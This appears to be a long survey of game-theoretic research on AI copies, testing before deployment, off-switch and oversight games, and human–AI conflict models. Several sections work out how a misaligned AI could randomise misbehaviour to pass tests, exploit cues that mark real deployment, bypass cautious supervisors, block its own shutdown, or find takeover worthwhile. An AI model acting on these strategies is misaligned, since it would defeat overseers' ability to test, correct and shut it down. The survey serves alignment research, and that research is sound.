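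The analyst can draw the second version as a single player whose information set contains both copies' decision points. As Kundu and colleagues explain, this doesn't settle whether a copy that changes its choice would change it at both points or only at its own. Switching from cooperating to defecting lowers the copy's payoff from 2 to 1 if the change applies at both points, but raises it from 2 to 3 if the change applies only at its own. Evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, supports the first calculation. Causal decision theory, which counts only what the choice causes, supports the second.

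The case for treating copies as separate players rests on the causal view. One copy's choice doesn't affect the other's, and the other may already have decided. Their choices match because they have a common origin, just as two clocks can show the same time even though moving the hands of one doesn't move the hands of the other. Matching also doesn't guarantee cooperation, since identical reasoners could both defect. Exact copies are rare in practice because two agents would need the same underlying model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. Agents working for different users will normally have different instructions.

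The dispute is easier to settle if we first ask who controls the copies' behaviour. A developer who sets one policy for both copies, and wants both to do well, should choose cooperation. This requires no controversial decision theory, because the developer's choice causes both copies' behaviour. If two rival users can each instruct their own copy, the users are separate players and the standard argument for defection applies. The hard case is a copy that reasons for itself about what to do, because the prediction then depends on how it reasons.

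Copies that share a goal raise a different problem. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, treat a team with common payoffs as one player with imperfect recall. This player forgets what one team member knows before making the move of another member who doesn't know it. They study games between two opposing teams, where it matters how the members randomise.

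Suppose two copies each choose north or south while an opponent guesses where they will go. The copies win if they choose the same place and the opponent guesses the other one. If they agree beforehand to follow a single coin toss, they win half the time. If each tosses its own coin, they win a quarter of the time, and no other way of randomising independently guarantees them more. In 1953 Harold Kuhn proved that a player with perfect recall loses nothing by randomising separately at each decision, but a team or a forgetful player can lose a great deal. An analyst who merges copies into one player therefore has to say whether the copies share a source of randomness.

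### What language models do when told they are similar

Kundu and colleagues also define an equilibrium for agents that are similar but not identical. An agent considering a new strategy assumes that the other agent will make the same change with probability b and otherwise keep its current strategy. At b = 0 this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1 the agents act as exact copies. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that leaves mutual cooperation expects a payoff of b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b. This is less than the 2 it gets from mutual cooperation when b is above 1/2, so cooperation is the only equilibrium above that threshold and defection is the only one below it.

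The concept doesn't always yield a prediction. Some symmetric games have no such equilibrium for any b strictly between 0 and 1. A four-price version of the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers have an incentive to undercut each other, has none when b is between 2/5 and 1/2.

Kundu and colleagues tested whether nine language models behave this way by telling them that another agent's decision-making was X% similar to theirs, with X ranging from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. They also told the models that the agents were independently maximising their own points and that the other agent had the same information. Each model played ten single-round games of the prisoner's dilemma at each similarity level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

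| Model | Cooperation rate as stated similarity rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% throughout |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls to 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Rises from 0% to 100%, with a sharp switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Rises from 0% to 100% over several levels |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from 0% to 100% |
| GPT-4o | Mixes at every level, cooperating slightly more as similarity rises |

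The six models whose cooperation rose from 0% to 100% reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% similarity. Their written reasoning rarely mentions total welfare and suggests that they were mostly pursuing their own points. Many treated the similarity score as the probability that the other agent would make the same choice, and based their calculations on it. GPT-5.4 mini treated the other agent as a separate decision-maker and defected even at 100% similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5 argued both ways in different samples at 80% similarity.

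Results with different payoffs give some support to the equilibrium concept. When the researchers raised the benefit of cooperation so that the predicted threshold fell to 20% or 10%, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost always once similarity reached somewhere between 10% and 30%. Gemini also switched more sharply, close to the predicted 50%, when it reasoned for longer about the original game. But in a three-player game with a predicted threshold of 50%, DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time.

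Results from other variations are harder to reconcile with careful reasoning about copies. When the prompt described the agents as a certain percentage "different", Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference and Claude stopped cooperating altogether. The researchers also told models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which are unrelated to how an agent decides. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised such scores as noise, yet when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. So a model's cooperation doesn't show that it has good evidence of facing a copy, and anyone who could fabricate a high score might be able to exploit the model.

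How similarity is measured also affects the outcome. In one comparison, when the similarity score was the share of questions two models answered identically on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge, the models defected almost every time and averaged 1.02 points. When they instead judged each other's similarity from their answers and explanations on the same test, they gave much higher scores and averaged 1.62 points. An analyst who plans to treat two agents as one policy would need to measure how similar they are in the decision at hand, and agreement on exam questions is a poor substitute.

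These were mostly smaller or cheaper models, so the exact rates may not apply to the strongest ones. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models tended to be more favourable to evidential decision theory. If that trend continues, modelling similar AI systems as independent players will become less accurate.

### Tests that the AI cannot tell from the real case

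Running several copies of an AI from the same starting state, some in tests and one on a real task, creates a player that doesn't know which copy it is. Resetting one AI's memory between tests has the same effect. Game theorists call a player absentminded if one of its information sets contains two points on the same path through the game tree, so it can't tell whether it has already moved.

Suppose an AI faces k tests and one real case and can't tell them apart. It misbehaves with the same probability p each time, and gains only if it passes every test and then misbehaves in the real case. Its chance of gaining is p(1 − p)^k. Raising p makes misbehaviour in the real case more likely but passing every test less likely, and the chance of gaining is highest at p = 1/(k + 1).

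An absentminded AI, which can't tell tests from the real case, has to randomise to gain at all, because it never gains if it always behaves and fails the first test if it always misbehaves. With one test, it does best by misbehaving half the time, which gives it a 25% chance of gaining. With nine tests, it does best by misbehaving a tenth of the time, and its chance falls to about 3.9%. An AI that can tell tests from the real case can behave well in every test and misbehave in the real case, so it is certain to gain and the tests do not deter it.

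*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which such tests help. Screening catches a misaligned AI before deployment, and disciplining makes it behave better if it is deployed. With nine tests in the simple example, the AI fails at least one test 61% of the time, and if deployed it behaves well 90% of the time. As the number of tests grows, the AI becomes more cautious, so its rate of good behaviour in deployment approaches 100%, but its chance of failing at least one test never rises above about 63%.

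Chen and colleagues reach a more favourable result for screening by changing one payoff. Their misaligned AI gets R if it is deployed and behaves badly, 0 if it is rejected and −1 if it is deployed and behaves well, so it prefers rejection to behaving well once deployed. If the tester deploys the AI only if it passes every test, the AI's best reply to N tests is to behave well with probability N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1). With R = 1, this is 25% for one test and 45% for nine, which leaves a chance of less than 0.1% of passing all nine. This probability of behaving well stays below R/(R + 1) however many tests there are, so a long enough series almost certainly catches the AI.

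A small change in the other direction has the opposite effect. Suppose the AI gets 10 from misbehaving when deployed and 1 from behaving well, so it mildly prefers deployment to rejection even if it has to behave. With nine or more tests, its best policy is to behave well every time, in deployment as well as in the tests, so the tests never need to catch it. A perfect test record can come from an aligned AI or from a misaligned one deterred by the tests, and whether the difference matters depends on whether the deployment resembles the tests.

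### Commitment and memory

The tester's incentives also matter. In Chen and colleagues' model, the tester gets G if it deploys an AI that behaves well, −1 if it deploys one that misbehaves, and 0 if it doesn't deploy. The tester can't punish the AI or restrict its options. An aligned AI shares the tester's payoffs. If R is at most 1/G, the tester can at best screen out misaligned AIs. If R is larger, a misaligned AI values deployment enough that the tester may profit from deploying it.

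Suppose R = 9, G = 1 and the AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. Without tests, the tester gets 0 on average, whether or not it deploys. The table shows the most the tester can get, or approach with many tests.

| | Tester can commit to a testing policy | Tester cannot commit |
|---|---|---|
| **AI cannot tell tests from deployment or recall earlier tests** | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| **AI recalls earlier tests** | 0.9 | 0 |

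A tester who can commit to a rule sets a threshold slightly under 90% and deploys any AI that behaves well in at least that share of a long series of tests. A misaligned AI then behaves well about 90% of the time, in tests and in deployment, and is worth 0.8 to the tester. The tester would get only 0.5 by knowing for certain which AIs are misaligned and rejecting them.

Without commitment, this arrangement fails. If a misaligned AI behaved well often enough to be worth deploying, the tester would deploy it whatever the tests showed, so the AI would have no reason to behave well. In equilibrium, it behaves well just often enough to make the tester indifferent about deploying it, which is half the time in this example. Two tests are enough for this, and the tester's payoff is 0.5.

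An AI that remembers earlier tests can still be uncertain whether the current episode is real if the tester draws the number of tests at random. If the tester can commit to a strategy in advance, this works as well as imperfect recall. If the tester can't commit, the AI knows that the last possible episode must be real and misbehaves there, so a tester who is worried about misalignment won't deploy it then. The episode before it becomes the last possible one, and the same reasoning applies. Chen and colleagues prove that without commitment, the tester can do no better than decide without tests.

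Forgetting is therefore worth 0.5 to a tester who can't commit, and an analyst needs a reason to assume that a system forgets. Some systems might forget by design. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* gives the example of a medical AI that looks for blood donors and deletes what it learned about unsuitable patients. *Conditional Recall* (2025) proposes secure hardware that can prove to outsiders which program an agent is running, which would make a promise to forget credible. A deletion rule is enough in these cases, which concern private information and past offers, but hiding the difference between a test and the real world is much harder.

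### How far the results extend

Chen and colleagues show that screening can still work when the AI sees cues about whether it is in a test or a real case. If every cue also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability, enough tests will still catch a misaligned AI almost every time, though many more may be needed. In the simple example with nine tests, suppose a cue appears in every real case and has a 10% chance of appearing in each test. The AI's best strategy is to misbehave exactly when it sees the cue, which raises its chance of gain from 3.9% to 38.7%. If the cue appears only in real cases, the AI is certain to gain.

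Chen and colleagues also assume that the tester recognises all misbehaviour in a test, and that an AI's actions in tests have no consequences outside them. They suggest that economically valuable tasks may be harder to simulate and to judge. They also leave out what happens after a failure. A misaligned AI might take more risks if it expected the tester to replace it with another with similar goals. Finally, they assume that the AI follows the plan it would have chosen in advance. An absentminded player can have reasons to revise such a plan midway, depending on how it forms beliefs about where it is in the game.

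Kovařík accepts the theorems but thinks some readers find them too reassuring. More capable systems respond to more features of their surroundings, so a tester has to reproduce more of those features to make a test convincing. Kovařík thinks random test data won't solve this, because it would almost never include the situations in which an AI would most want to misbehave. A capable AI may also learn which kinds of misbehaviour its evaluators fail to notice.

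The number of times an AI acts after deployment also matters. Chen and colleagues' AI acts once, while a commercial system may act millions of times. Kovařík imagines an AI that behaves well in 99.99% of interactions and attempts a takeover in the rest. A thousand perfectly realistic tests would have less than a 10% chance of catching it, but over a million real interactions it would almost certainly attempt a takeover at least once.

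## Shutdown, oversight and conflict between people and AI systems

Tests before deployment can miss an AI that misbehaves once in ten thousand interactions, so people will also want to be able to switch a system off later. Whether the AI would let them depends on its incentives. Researchers have modelled those incentives with games that differ in who moves when, what each side knows and whose interests the AI pursues. The predictions range from willing deference to all-out war, and differences in the shape of the game tree explain only part of that range.

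### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard model. An AI is considering an action worth U to its human supervisor. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for an answer. Both sides get U if the action goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't, so the AI wants whatever the supervisor wants, but only the supervisor knows U. Suppose U is +4 with probability 90% and −6 with probability 10%.

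```
Chance sets the action's value, which only the supervisor sees
The AI chooses
├── act ................... +4 or −6
├── switch itself off ..... 0
└── defer
    └── the supervisor chooses
        ├── allow ......... +4 or −6
        └── switch off .... 0
```

If the AI acts without deferring, its average payoff is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3.0. A rational supervisor allows the action when it is worth 4 and stops it when it is worth −6, so the AI's average payoff from deferring is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The AI gains 0.6 by deferring, which is the average loss the supervisor prevents.

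In general, deferring gains the AI E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0) compared with switching itself off (3.6 here) and E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) compared with acting (0.6 here). Its gain over the better of these alternatives is the smaller of the two amounts. Neither amount can be negative, so the AI never loses by deferring to a rational supervisor, and it gains whenever the action has some chance of being good and some chance of being bad.

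The payoff table has another Nash equilibrium, in which the AI acts and the supervisor plans to switch it off whatever the action is worth. Deferring would then give 0, and the supervisor's plan has no effect because the AI never defers. Subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium, since a supervisor who knew that the action was worth 4 would allow it. Removing dominated plans from the table also rules it out, so the prediction of deference doesn't depend on how the analyst divides up the moves.

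The value of deferring depends on what the supervisor knows. If the switch went off at random one time in ten, deferring would give 2.7 and the AI would rather act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an AI has no reason to defer to a human whom the analyst models as a lottery. The problem is that this lottery is independent of U. A chance move that tracked U would give the AI as much reason to defer as a person would. The AI's uncertainty also matters. If it is sure that U is 4, a perfect supervisor adds nothing and an imperfect one can only do harm.

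### Supervisors who make mistakes

If the tree and the outcome payoffs stay the same but the supervisor chooses correctly only 80% of the time, deferring gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 4 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 6 = 2.76. Acting without asking gives 3.0, so the AI does that instead. Deferring is better only if the supervisor's accuracy is above 6/7, or about 86%. The prediction reverses entirely because the supervisor is less rational.

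Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a less harmful kind of error, in which the supervisor allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), so mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. With β = 2, the supervisor allows 88% of good actions and 5% of bad ones, and deferring is still the best choice, with an expected payoff of 3.14. With β = 3, that payoff falls to 2.78. They also give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let its passenger switch it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a later restatement, allows for such cases by requiring an AI to shut down on request, and not to try to prevent such requests, only in specified circumstances. It also lets the AI encourage a shutdown request when its own actions would lead to catastrophe.

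Game theory normally assumes that players are rational, so a supervisor who errs at random is hard to model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) therefore rebuilds the game tree with two opening moves by Nature, the usual name for chance. Nature first picks the action's value, then whether the supervisor has the true preferences or exactly the opposite ones. The AI sees neither move, so its four decision points form one information set. The supervisor is now always rational but has the wrong preferences 20% of the time.

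| | Action worth +4 | Action worth −6 |
|---|---|---|
| **True preferences** | 72% likely; deferring gives 4 | 8% likely; deferring gives 0 |
| **Opposite preferences** | 18% likely; deferring gives 0 | 2% likely; deferring gives −6 |

The average is again 2.76. (The printed theorem has the wrong probability in its last term, but the proof has the right one.) Representing the error through a chance move and the supervisor's payoffs, instead of as a flaw in the supervisor's rationality, does not change the prediction.

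The new tree makes it easy to separate two kinds of supervisor mistake. If the supervisor allows every good action but stops only half the bad ones, deferring gives 3.6 − 0.3 = 3.3 and the AI defers. If the supervisor stops every bad action but also blocks a fifth of the good ones, deferring gives 2.88 and the AI acts. Good actions are so common that blocking a fifth of them loses more than allowing half the bad ones. This AI would therefore defer to a lax supervisor and bypass a cautious one, which is a problem for a designer who wants cautious oversight.

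All these trees assume that an AI that has deferred can't reverse that decision. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a signalling game, in which the AI receives a message about human preferences and can then block its own shutdown or cause it. With this extra move, the AI would block a shutdown by the supervisor who is right 80% of the time, because after that supervisor presses the switch, the action is still good with probability 0.18/0.26, or 69%, and worth 0.92 on average. The AI would comply with a perfect supervisor, since pressing the switch would prove that the action was bad.

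### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The supervisor in the original game knows everything relevant, which is hard to assume of someone overseeing a very capable system. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps shared payoffs and a rational supervisor but gives each side a private observation. In its main example, an AI has code that deletes files. The AI can see whether the code is legacy or modern, while only the supervisor can see which version of the operating system is running. All four combinations are equally likely, and both sides get 0 if the code doesn't run.

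| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always defers, a supervisor on version 1.0 expects −1 from running the code and switches the AI off, while a supervisor on version 2.0 expects 2 and allows it. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. But an AI with legacy code would get 1 on average by running it and −0.5 by deferring, so always deferring isn't a Nash equilibrium. In the best joint plan, the AI runs legacy code without asking and defers only on modern code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Since both players are rational and want the same thing, the AI's refusal to defer comes from the information sets alone.

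If the AI could first report which code it had, the supervisor would block exactly the two bad combinations. The AI would then always defer, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an AI can always defer to a supervisor who knows everything relevant that the AI knows, and never needs to defer to one who knows nothing relevant that the AI doesn't.

Between these extremes, giving the supervisor better information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always defers if the supervisor sees only the first digit of the version number, and the average payoff is 1. If the supervisor sees the whole number, under the best plan the AI runs one of the two types of code without asking, and the average payoff rises to 4/3.

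Communication can do the same. Suppose the AI sees which of three scripts it has, the supervisor sees which of three computers is in use, and all nine combinations are equally likely.

| | Script A | Script B | Script C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computer 1** | 5 | −2 | 2 |
| **Computer 2** | −2 | 5 | 2 |
| **Computer 3** | −9 | −9 | −1 |

Without messages, the best plan is that the AI always defers and the supervisor allows everything on the first two computers, for a total of 10 across the nine cases. If the AI can send one of two messages, it does best to use them for A and B and to run C without asking, for a total of 5 + 5 + 3 = 13. If it asked about C, it would have to reuse the message for A or B, and C would add only 2. With a third message for C, the AI always defers again and the total reaches 14. Garber and colleagues prove that a single extra message can change an AI from always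 deferring to almost never deferring.

Better information for the supervisor can make the AI defer less even when the supervisor infers nothing from the AI's decision to ask. In that case, the better information can even lower the payoff they share.

In these examples the AI bypasses the supervisor for the supervisor's own good. But people can't easily check that an AI shares their payoffs, and one that didn't would also act without asking. It may be worth accepting a payoff of 1 instead of 7/4 to keep the AI deferring. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) encourages deference in an adapted version of the game by changing the AI's payoffs to penalise any first move that permanently removes later options. In the file-deletion game, a penalty above 1.5 for acting without asking and above 0.5 for switching itself off would be enough to make always deferring an equilibrium.

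Changing the outcome payoffs can also lead the AI not to defer. If waiting for an answer lowered the payoff by more than 0.6 in the original game, the AI would act without waiting, even with a perfect supervisor. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave with showing that the original result holds only if getting feedback doesn't lower the payoff.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models two AIs that can each choose between two actions or ask a supervisor, who follows a fixed rule and is sometimes wrong. With two AIs, whether one asks depends on what both believe about the payoffs. In one example, the AIs don't know whether each has an action that is best whatever the other does, or whether they are in a contest like rock-paper-scissors. For some beliefs, an AI asks more often as the supervisor becomes less reliable,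 which never happens with a single AI that shares the supervisor's payoffs.

### Asking and overseeing at the same time

A supervisor can't always be waiting for the AI to ask. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the AI and its supervisor choose simultaneously at every step. A fixed, pretrained policy proposes an action. The AI either carries it out ("plays") or "asks", while the supervisor either trusts or oversees. The supervisor can correct the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the supervisor oversees. The supervisor can't stop an AI that plays, because the model is meant for settings where forcing an intervention is too expensive.

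Overman and Bayati's main guarantee is that if the AI gains by switching from asking to playing in some state, the supervisor doesn't lose. It needs two conditions. The first is that the game is a potential game, in which each player's total payoff is a shared quantity plus a private part that the player's own plan can't affect. The AI's gain from switching therefore equals the change in the shared quantity. The supervisor's payoff changes by that amount plus any change in the supervisor's private part, which may depend on what the AI does. The second condition, which they call the ask-burden assumption, is that this private part doesn't fall when the AI asks less. The supervisor therefore gains at least as much as the AI.

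Giving both sides the same reward satisfies both conditions, but it also makes the guarantee nearly true by definition. In the first experiment, the shared reward drops by 50 for an unsafe action and by 0.1 each time the AI asks or the supervisor oversees. One example, which ignores the small penalty for each step, is a state where the proposed action is unsafe and oversight would correct it.

| | Supervisor: trust | Supervisor: oversee |
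|---|---|---|
| **AI: play** | −50 | −50.1 |
| **AI: ask** | −50.1 | −0.2 |

"Ask, oversee" is an equilibrium, but so is "play, trust", because asking wastes 0.1 if the supervisor trusts and overseeing wastes 0.1 if the AI plays. The guarantee still holds, since switching from asking to playing while the supervisor trusts raises the reward for both from −50.1 to −50. The guarantee rules out a conflict of interest over the AI's autonomy, but not a failure to coordinate.

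This failure arises because the game tree has the AI and the supervisor choose simultaneously. If the supervisor saw the request before choosing, as in the off-switch game, the supervisor would oversee after a request, so the AI would ask, and this would be the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. With simultaneous choices, "play, trust" survives refinements based on small mistakes because each side would do strictly worse by changing its choice alone. A penalty of 5,000 would not remove this equilibrium either.

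It is fragile in another way, however, because either side would switch if it put the other's chance of cooperating above 0.2%. That may be why the experiments turned out well, since training began with each side intervening about half the time. In a grid world with lava, which the pretrained policy had not been trained on, violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 training iterations, even though the simulated supervisor only picked safe moves at random. Overman and Bayati also trained language models on 144 scenarios involving tools such as email and payment services, and these too learned to coordinate oversight at risky points. A language model also played the supervisor, so we don't know how well people would coordinate.

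A further theorem is that the safe joint plan with the least oversight is an equilibrium if the players consider only changes that keep the system safe. This restriction excludes "play, trust" by assumption. The main guarantee also weakens when the rewards are not quite shared. If each side's reward includes a private part of at most κ per step, a switch to playing that benefits the AI can lower the supervisor's total reward by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the present one. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, this is 40, almost as much as the penalty for an unsafe action.

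### Attack or ignore

In the games so far, the AI has wanted what its supervisor wants, or nearly that. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider a misaligned AI of roughly human ability that pursues goals of its own. Under present law, the AI is its developer's property, and the developer would want to retrain it or replace it with one that serves the company better. Either would defeat the AI's goals. Their model therefore treats switching the AI off as an attack, whereas in the off-switch game it was a correction that the AI welcomed. Each payoff pair lists humanity's payoff first.

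| | AI: attack | AI: ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity: attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humanity: ignore** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

The payoffs reflect four assumptions: a successful attacker takes what the other side had, fighting destroys value, attacking is better than defending, and mutual attacks destroy the most. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, so the only equilibrium is for both sides to attack.

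Changing the order of moves doesn't change the prediction of conflict. If humanity moves first and the AI sees the move, the AI attacks whatever humanity does, so humanity attacks too. If the first attack leaves the other side unable to respond, whoever moves first attacks and gets 5000. The order can decide who wins, but the prediction comes from the payoffs. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs are possible. If a lone attack were worth less than 3000 to both sides, perhaps because each depended on things that the other would destroy, mutual restraint would be an equilibrium too. If this were true of only one side, the other would still attack and both would end up fighting.

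Threatening the AI with legal penalties adds little, because it already expects people to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted, would be enough. With such protections, humanity's uncooperative option is to exploit the AI, which gives humanity 3500 and the AI 1500 if the AI obeys. The AI obeys because fighting would give it only 1000, and humanity exploits it because leaving it alone would give only 3000. This peace depends on the exact payoffs. If a lone attack were worth 3999 instead of 5000, giving the AI the 1000 it needs would leave humanity with 2999, less than the 3000 it gets by leaving the AI alone. Humanity might also withdraw the protections later, and an AI that expected this would attack now.

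### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein propose instead to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Courts can enforce ordinary sales, though not a promise not to destroy the other side, because the victim might not survive to sue. In their example, a buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 without a contract and 2 with one, while an honest sale gives each side 3. The two sides can trade repeatedly, but an attack ends the game and gives the totals in the conflict table. After 1,667 sales each side has 5,001, more than it could get by attacking. The proposal changes the payoffs of a single sale and adds new moves and repetition to the game tree.

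The result is a stag hunt, in which "both trade" and "both attack" are equilibria, as Salib and Goldstein note. They ignore discounting because they say it would generally just mean more rounds before trade is the better choice. But if the players are too impatient, no number of rounds is enough. If each side values the next sale at d times the present one, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only when d is above 0.9994. With one sale a day, this means valuing a gain a year from now at more than about 80% of the same gain today.

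Whether trading is better than attacking also depends on trust. Let V be the value of trading forever, and let x be the probability that the other side trades rather than attacking at once. The expected payoff is xV from trading and 1000 + 4000x from attacking. If V is above 5000, trading is better when x exceeds 1000/(V − 4000).

| Weight on the next sale (d) | Value of trading forever | Trade if the other side's chance of trading exceeds |
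|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3,000 | never |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 0.9997 | 10,000 | 17% |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 4% |

Salib and Goldstein appeal to risk dominance, a criterion from Harsanyi and Selten. Here it favours the choice that does better if the other side is equally likely to attack or not, which is trade only when V is above 6,000. V would easily exceed that if trade is as lucrative as they expect, but if V were just over 5,000, each side would need to be nearly certain that the other won't attack before choosing trade.

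Trade also lasts only if the two sides don't know when it will end. If they knew, each would attack at the last sale, because the 5000 from attacking is far more than the 3 from trading. Expecting this, they would attack earlier. Salib and Goldstein accept this point in a footnote, yet their appendix finds cooperation in a game with exactly three rounds. Cooperation survives there because an attacker's total is always 10, whatever it earned before. After two rounds of trade each side has 8, so trading again would raise its total to 12, while attacking would leave it with 10. If attackers kept their earlier gains, an attacker would end with 18 and cooperation would break down. Risk dominance doesn't settle the appendix's game either, because a side loses 2 whether it departs alone from mutual trade or from mutual attack.

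Trade could end if AIs no longer gain anything from human work. Salib and Goldstein reply with the economic idea of comparative advantage. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour should pay an accountant $300 to do her taxes even if she could do them herself in half an hour, because she could earn $500 in that time. AIs might likewise hire people who are worse than they are at everything. This could continue for a long time, but Salib and Goldstein concede that if it stops, the rights will no longer protect anyone. Even for perfectly patient players, a 0.1% chance after each sale that trade ends for good reduces the value of trade to 3,000.

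Salib and Goldstein's remedy for mistrust is to grant the rights early, before AIs can attack. An AI that sees humanity committed to trade gets V by trading and 5000 by attacking, so it trades. As with any first move, this works only if humanity can't reverse it, but humanity moves again in every round and could withdraw the rights. To reassure readers who fear granting rights too soon, Salib and Goldstein say that people would override those rights after a violent attack by AIs. A threat to withdraw the rights only after an attack would support peace, but the AI would have to trust humanity not to withdraw them for other reasons. An early grant therefore works better as evidence of humanity's intentions than as a commitment. The evidence is still fairly good, because people would be giving up full control over systems too weak to demand anything.

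### Conflict over time and with more players

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) also criticizes the single-round table. It argues that models with one turn and only "attack" and "surrender" as options are too static and underestimate people's ability to show that they are willing to cooperate. It adds that AIs currently have no way to deal with humans who break an agreement. Enforceable contracts would give AIs a way to do so, at least in small disputes.

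*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models the conflict over many periods. The AI earns r in every period, and in each one people switch it off with probability p. The AI can instead take over. Takeover always succeeds and ends the risk of shutdown, but it reduces the AI's payoff once by C. If the AI weights each period by γ relative to the one before, cooperating is worth r/(1 − γ(1 − p)) and taking over immediately is worth γr/(1 − γ) − C. With γ = 0.99 and p = 1%, these come to about 50.25r and 99r − C, so takeover is better for the AI if C is below 48.75r. With γ = 0.9 and the same p, they are about 9.17r and 9r − C, so cooperating is better even if C is zero.

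Patience therefore makes conflict more likely here but peace more likely in the trading model, because the two models value victory differently. Saklakov's AI goes on earning r forever without people, whereas an attacker in the trading model gets a fixed sum and loses its trading partner. If losing human partners halved the AI's income, takeover at γ = 0.99 would be worth at most 49.5r, and the AI would no longer gain by attempting it. The same would be true if takeover succeeded only half the time and failure left the AI with nothing.

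Saklakov proves that if the AI loses nothing by taking over, no stable peaceful equilibrium exists, because people who foresee the takeover will shut the AI down first. But the AI's incentive to take over depends on p. If people would never switch it off, cooperating would be worth 100r and takeover at most 99r, so the AI would have no reason to take over. In this model, a believable promise never to switch the AI off would bring peace, though it is hard to see why people would keep that promise to an AI whose goals they oppose.

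*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) gives the AI the option of gradually moving key industry off Earth, so that it depends less on infrastructure that people control. An AI with this option has less need to fight while it is still building up. In the trading model, though, if players expect the AI to leave, they also expect trade to end, which can remove the reason for peace.

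All these conflict models treat humanity as one player. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company keeps the benefit of replacing its AI while everyone shares the risk of retaliation, so the company might provoke a conflict that humanity as a whole would avoid. The number of human groups also matters. When trading is worth 10,000, the AI needs to be at least 17% confident that nobody will attack. If a single attack is enough to start a war, and each group independently holds back with probability 95%, the chance that nobody attacks falls below 17% once there are 35 groups.

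The strongest reply in Salib and Goldstein's article is that law coordinates people. Judges, police and companies follow the law by default, so giving AIs rights could make many groups of people behave more like a single player. They also suggest that copies of an AI with the same goals would act as one player. Rival AIs might not, and Saklakov leaves open whether two misaligned systems would join forces against people or compete with each other.

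## Models of users, developers and regulators

Models of AI regulation, unlike the conflict models, divide people into users, developers and regulators, who want different things. These models are used to study whether safe systems and trust in them can still emerge.

Many of these models use evolutionary game theory, in which plans spread through a population according to their payoffs, and nobody has to work out an equilibrium. Members of each group meet members of the other groups at random and sometimes copy a peer with a higher payoff. If a share x of users trust and the rest refuse, x changes at the rate x(1 − x)(f_T − f_N), where f_T and f_N are the average payoffs from trusting and refusing. In a finite population, copying also involves chance. In the simulations below, a user whose payoff is 4 lower than another's copies that user only about 60% of the time. This method starts from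 a payoff table, so the order of moves and what players observe affect the result only through the plans the table includes.

### Three populations

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) gives users, developers and regulators two options each. A user either trusts and adopts an AI system or refuses it, a developer makes the system safe or unsafe, and a regulator enforces the rules or doesn't. Each chooses without seeing the others' choices. The regulator is funded only if users adopt the system. The table shows the payoffs when the user trusts the system, using the paper's simulation values for cheap enforcement. The paper varies the harm from an unsafe system, and the table uses a value of −0.4 from a later study by many of the same researchers.

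| When the user trusts | User | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe system, rules enforced | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe system, rules not enforced | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe system, rules enforced | −0.4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe system, rules not enforced | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |

If the user refuses, a safe developer and an enforcing regulator each lose the 0.5 they spent, and everyone else gets 0.

The regulator does better by not enforcing, whatever the others do. Without enforcement, a developer saves 0.5 by building an unsafe system, so developers do this and users refuse to adopt the systems. A larger fine changes nothing because the regulator never imposes it. If an unsafe system is still worth something to users, they adopt it. Eliminating dominated plans leads to the same predictions, so they don't depend on how people learn.

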